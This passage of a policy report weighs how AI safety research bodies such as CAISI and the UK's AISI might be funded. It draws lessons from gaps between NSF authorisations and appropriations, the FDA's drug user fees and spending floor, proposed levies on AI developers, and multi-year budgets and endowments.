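Such laws usually authorise a yearly sum, but Congress seldom provides all of it. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) lists what Congress authorised and appropriated for NSF in each year since 1951. Laws authorised a specific sum for 37 of the years between 1969 and 2025, and NSF received less than that sum in 35 of them, excluding the 2009 stimulus. Most of the gaps before 2000 were under 10%. The gaps grew after 2002, when Congress began to authorise fast increases because it feared that the United States was losing its technological lead.

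| NSF, billions of dollars | Years | Authorised | Appropriated | Share provided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF Authorization Act (2002) | 2003–07 | 37.7 | 27.9 | 74% |
| America COMPETES Act (2007) | 2008–10 | 22.1 | 19.5 | 88% |
| COMPETES Reauthorization Act (2010) | 2011–13 | 23.5 | 20.7 | 88% |
| CHIPS and Science Act (2022) | 2023–25 | 44.3 | 27.0 | 61% |

The 2009 stimulus gave NSF a one-time addition of $3.0 billion. Counting it would raise the second row to 102%. For 2026, the CHIPS and Science Act authorised $17.8 billion for NSF, and Congress provided about $8.75 billion, or 49% of that amount.

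NSF's appropriation grew by about 2.6% a year between 2003 and 2013, while these laws authorised much faster growth. It grew at almost the same rate between 2014 and 2022, when no authorisation was in force. Growth in the first period might have been slower without the laws, since that period included a recession and automatic cuts, but they did not produce the growth they authorised.

The America COMPETES Act, which passed the House by 367 votes to 57, aimed to double the combined budgets of NSF, the Department of Energy's science office, and NIST's laboratories and buildings in seven years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisiting the Doubling Effort*, appropriations grew only fast enough to double the budgets in 11 years. In 2010 Congress adopted roughly that slower pace as its new target, and growth then slowed to a pace that would have taken 22 years.

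The two COMPETES acts also created 28 new programmes and authorised a specific sum for each. By 2013, agencies had fully implemented only ARPA-E and partly implemented five others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The America COMPETES Acts*. Existing programmes mostly continued, though usually with less than the authorised sum. CAISI already has staff and a budget, so it would probably also continue, but with less than its authorised sum.

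The CHIPS and Science Act gave semiconductor programmes about $52.7 billion directly, but it only authorised science funding, which Congress still had to appropriate later. The Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Update* put the first-year shortfall for NSF, NIST and the Department of Energy's science office at 12%. The Federation's *CHIPS and Science Funding Gaps Continues to Stifle Scientific Competitiveness* put the gap a year later at over $8 billion, out of $26.8 billion authorised. A programme to build regional technology centres had received 5% of its $10 billion. Olson would have expected chipmakers to fare better, because they were a small group that knew what it stood to gain.

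If Congress gave CAISI the same share of H.R. 9363's $20 million as it gave NSF under these four laws, the centre would get between $12 million and $18 million a year. Transformer suggests that permanent status might also help the centre attract staff. But a law that only lists duties would still let the White House dismiss a director or hold back reports, as happened in 2026. A legal duty to publish, with exceptions for dangerous details, might help the centre more than a larger authorised sum.

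### Reserving a third of AI research

In May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 colleagues called in the journal Science for major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. That is a far larger share than the 5% set aside in the genome project.

No leading developer or government seems to have adopted the rule. OpenAI made a smaller promise in July 2023, when it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new alignment team. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, Fortune reported that the team had never received that share. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was keeping its promise, because it did not publish how it divided its computing power.

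Britain will come close to a third in 2026/27 if all of AISI's work counts as safety research and none of UKRI's does. AISI's £60 million is about 30% of what the institute and UKRI's main AI budget will spend together that year. On the original plan, that share falls to 13% by 2029/30. Giving AISI £100 million a year would raise it only to 20%, and reaching a third would take about £200 million. In the United States, NSF requested $655 million for AI research in 2026. A third of that would be $218 million, almost 22 times what CAISI received.

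Requiring an agency to spend a third of its AI budget on safety would give officials a strong reason to relabel existing work, which is free and avoids upsetting people whose projects would otherwise be cut. Suppose 5% of the budget currently goes to safety. To reach a third, the agency must either move about 28% of the budget from other projects or relabel that much existing work on reliability, fairness or security as safety research.

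A set-aside for safety research is harder to police than some others. From 2017, American agencies with large outside research budgets had to spend at least 3.2% of them on small companies, and an auditor can check a company's size by counting its employees. Nobody has a test as simple as that for safety research. A government could avoid part of the problem by giving the reserved money to a separate body, such as AISI or a dedicated grant panel, which would decide what counts. That would not work for AI companies' own budgets, where most of the money is.

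### The drug-review fees of 1992

In the late 1980s, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) typically took 29 months to decide on a new drug. The agency blamed a shortage of reviewers and estimated that each month's delay cost a manufacturer $10 million. But companies had opposed fees for years because they thought the Treasury might keep the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*. They accepted fees in 1992 in return for promises that the FDA would meet deadlines and that the fees would add to public funding instead of replacing it. The first application fee was about $100,000, far less than a company gained if its drug reached the market even a month sooner.

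Congress enforced the second promise with a floor. The FDA may collect and spend the fees only if

public money spent on drug review ≥ public money spent in a base year × an inflation factor

The FDA's total public funding must pass a similar test, and each year's appropriation must specify the amount of the fees. The base year is now 1997. The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* gives a floor of $287.6 million for drug review. The agency spent $399.0 million of public money and collected $1.458 billion in fees. Cutting the public money by a third would save taxpayers $133 million but cost the FDA more than ten times as much in fees.

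The floor preserved the old level of public funding but did not make it grow. Appropriations paid for 2,390 posts in the FDA's human drugs programme in 1992 and 1,772 in 2007, when fees paid for another 1,143. By 2025, fees covered 77% of spending on drug review. In 2007 Congress also added a rule that lowered the fees by up to $65 million if public funding rose above its 2008 level.

A spending floor can hurt work it doesn't cover. When money is short, the FDA has to protect the drug review covered by its floor or lose its user fees, so it looks for savings elsewhere. Critics complained in the 2000s that this hurt the review of generic drugs. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers* reports that FDA staff feared similar cuts under the House's spending bill for 2026.

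Fees are also subject to the annual budget. After Congress expanded the FDA's fees in 2012, stopgap laws held the agency to the previous year's spending. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reported that the FDA could not spend the extra fees but still had to start work on the goals it had promised in return.

Congress has renewed the five-year fee law six times, and it next expires in September 2027. In August, the FDA published draft terms for 2028 to 2032 (law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter*, 2026). The agency has also sought to change some of the rules on public spending. The companies that pay the fees now defend the taxpayers' share, objecting that the changes could make the agency more dependent on fees (Gingery, *PDUFA VIII*, 2026).

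### What the fees did to speed, safety and independence

Reviews became much faster. By 2006 the median approval time was 13 months for ordinary drugs and six months for priority drugs. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier studies, cites evidence that the extra staff improved the FDA's performance.

Researchers disagree about whether faster reviews let through more dangerous drugs. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) found that 26.7% of drugs approved after the 1992 act later received the FDA's most serious warning or left the market, compared with 21.2% before it. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, looked only at the warnings and found no significant difference. Simple comparisons of the two periods cannot settle the question because the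 drugs and the monitoring of side effects also changed.

Delays in approving drugs also kill people. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated that quicker access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons took away at most about 56,000. Critics reply that the painkiller Vioxx alone did much more harm than this estimate allows.

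The FDA's deadlines for reviewing drugs may have been riskier than the fees it charged drug companies. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues found that the agency approved many drugs just before the deadline. He told the Harvard Gazette (2008) that safety might improve if the agency relied less on deadlines and more on steady growth in its resources. Congress could have charged fees without setting deadlines, but the companies might not have agreed to pay.

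The FDA pools the fees, so no company pays for its own review. But the agency negotiates its goals with the industry every five years, and *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* notes that the fee deals have made the relationship more cooperative. Cooperation can mean earlier advice and better applications, but it can also make a regulator reluctant to disappoint the companies that fund it. RAPS reports that fees of all kinds now provide about half of the FDA's budget.

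AI developers would have less reason than drug companies to accept a similar fee, because most of them are not waiting for a regulator's decision. The drug fee also pays mainly for reviews, so a close copy would fund tests of new models and leave out long-term research.

The spending floor is the part of the FDA's fee system most worth copying. Congress could let CAISI charge for tests only while public spending on its research stayed above a set level. Companies that wanted quick, credible tests would then have a reason to defend the research budget. To avoid repeating the FDA's experience, the floor would have to rise with the cost of the research instead of with general inflation.

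### Proposals to charge AI developers

*Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, uses the FDA as its model and recommends compulsory industry fees to keep AI regulators and outside evaluators independent. An early version of California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, would have let a new state office charge developers for its costs. Legislators removed the office before passing the bill in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

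Obernolte and Trahan's broader draft in Congress would require leading developers to have a licensed auditor, but Transformer notes that it would not make them follow the auditor's recommendations. Developers would presumably pay the auditors themselves, which would raise private money for checking models but give no public body money to spend on shared research.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that about 3% of AI companies' revenue might go to the government to spread the gains from AI more widely. A levy for safety research could be much smaller. If developers had a combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.1% would raise the $100 million a year that Obernolte thinks CAISI will need.

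A government can charge companies even if they don't need a licence. The European Union makes the largest online platforms pay for their own supervision, up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. American health insurers, and employers that run their own health plans, pay a few dollars a year per person covered into a fund for research that compares medical treatments. Congress created that fund for ten years in 2010 and renewed it for another ten in 2019. The American fund is the closer precedent for AI safety, because the levy pays for research and the companies get no regulatory decision in return.

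A levy on AI developers' revenue would grow with the industry but shrink in a slump, when developers might be cutting their own safety teams. The companies would notice the bill, as nuclear licence holders did, and could lobby against research they disliked. A fixed term of ten years would at least limit how often they had the chance.

### Money for several years

Annual votes give legislators the most control but make funding least certain for researchers. Funding for a fixed term is a compromise, and its value depends on whether the sum grows. Germany's federal and state governments have promised the Max Planck Society and other large research organisations 3% more each year from 2021 to 2030. These increases protect them from the slow loss to inflation built into AISI's original plan, which kept funding flat. They did not fully protect them in 2022, when German consumer prices rose by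 almost 7%.

A legislature can also take back money it has promised. Congress used to fund the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years in advance, partly to shield it from political pressure. In July 2025, Congress cancelled $1.1 billion that it had already approved for the next two years.

An endowment is harder to reverse, because the government hands over the whole sum at the start. In 2011 the British government gave £125 million to the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that tests teaching methods, to spend over about 15 years. An endowment for a body the size of AISI would cost much more. If it earned 4% a year above inflation, it would need £1.5 billion to pay out £60 million a year for ever, or about £490 million to pay that for ten years.

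Parliament would have little control over an endowed institute that did poor work or studied the wrong problems. An institute outside government might also lack AISI's access to secret information and perhaps to unreleased models. Endowments therefore suit theoretical research and university posts better than testing. For an institute like AISI, a five-year budget with a built-in annual rise would give researchers time to finish a project and still let ministers reconsider its funding.

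### Security, competition and growth

A government may protect research that it associates with security or economic rivalry, so how research is labelled can make a large difference to its funding. In its 2026 budget request, the Trump administration proposed 65% less for NSF's computer science directorate than in 2024, but 3% more for work that NSF counts as AI research. Congress refused cuts on that scale.

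Giving research an appealing label wins votes more easily than it wins funding. Supporters of the COMPETES acts and the CHIPS and Science Act argued that the country had to keep up with its competitors. Congress passed them but then provided much less money than it had authorised. The Senate committee, in its report on the 2026 budget, supported NSF research on the "transparency, interpretability, and explainability of AI" but didn't specify an amount.

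Presenting safety as a source of growth brings in business support. According to MeriTalk, Michael Kratsios told a House committee that CAISI should focus on standards, because good ones would help AI spread across many industries. Research on reliability fits that aim well, unlike research that might show a system is too dangerous to release.

Labeling safety research as security work encourages secrecy and excludes topics such as how AI affects jobs, much as the Pentagon's demand for military relevance narrowed computing research. An official who justified the budget by the need to beat China might also consider it a leak if a Chinese developer adopted an American method for keeping models under control, even though this would probably make Americans safer.

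### The case against protection

Legislators cannot use money in an emergency if they are unable to move it, and protecting one programme pushes cuts onto others, as the FDA's staff feared. The gap between authorised and appropriated sums can therefore be seen as partly the system working as intended. Committees can authorise spending without finding the money, but appropriators have to find it and compare research with everything else the government pays for. Opponents of the COMPETES acts also had serious arguments. They thought the increases were too expensive at a time of large deficits, doubted that the country was short of scientists, and worried that federal investment would distort markets.

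Protected programmes can also continue after they stop being useful. In 1954 Congress began to subsidise wool, partly because the armed forces needed it for uniforms. The government took wool off its list of strategic materials in 1960, but the payments continued until 1995. AI safety research could become outdated much faster. If developers changed how they build their systems, a law that required an institute to run particular tests could leave it measuring risks that no longer mattered.

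These are good reasons not to guarantee a sum forever, but they are much weaker objections to rules that make a loss visible. Inflation shrinks a flat budget without any legislator deciding that the research is worth less, so a legislature that leaves the sum alone is hardly exercising control. A government could publish what the budget buys each year, after accounting for researchers' pay and computing costs, and give notice before reducing it, while leaving legislators free to make cuts.

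An end date addresses the objection that a protected budget could continue after the work stops being useful. If the programme lapsed after, say, seven years unless the legislature renewed it, an outside review in the sixth year could judge whether the work was still useful. But the end date might fall in a year when few people are worried about AI, and a useful programme could then end because nobody found time to renew it.
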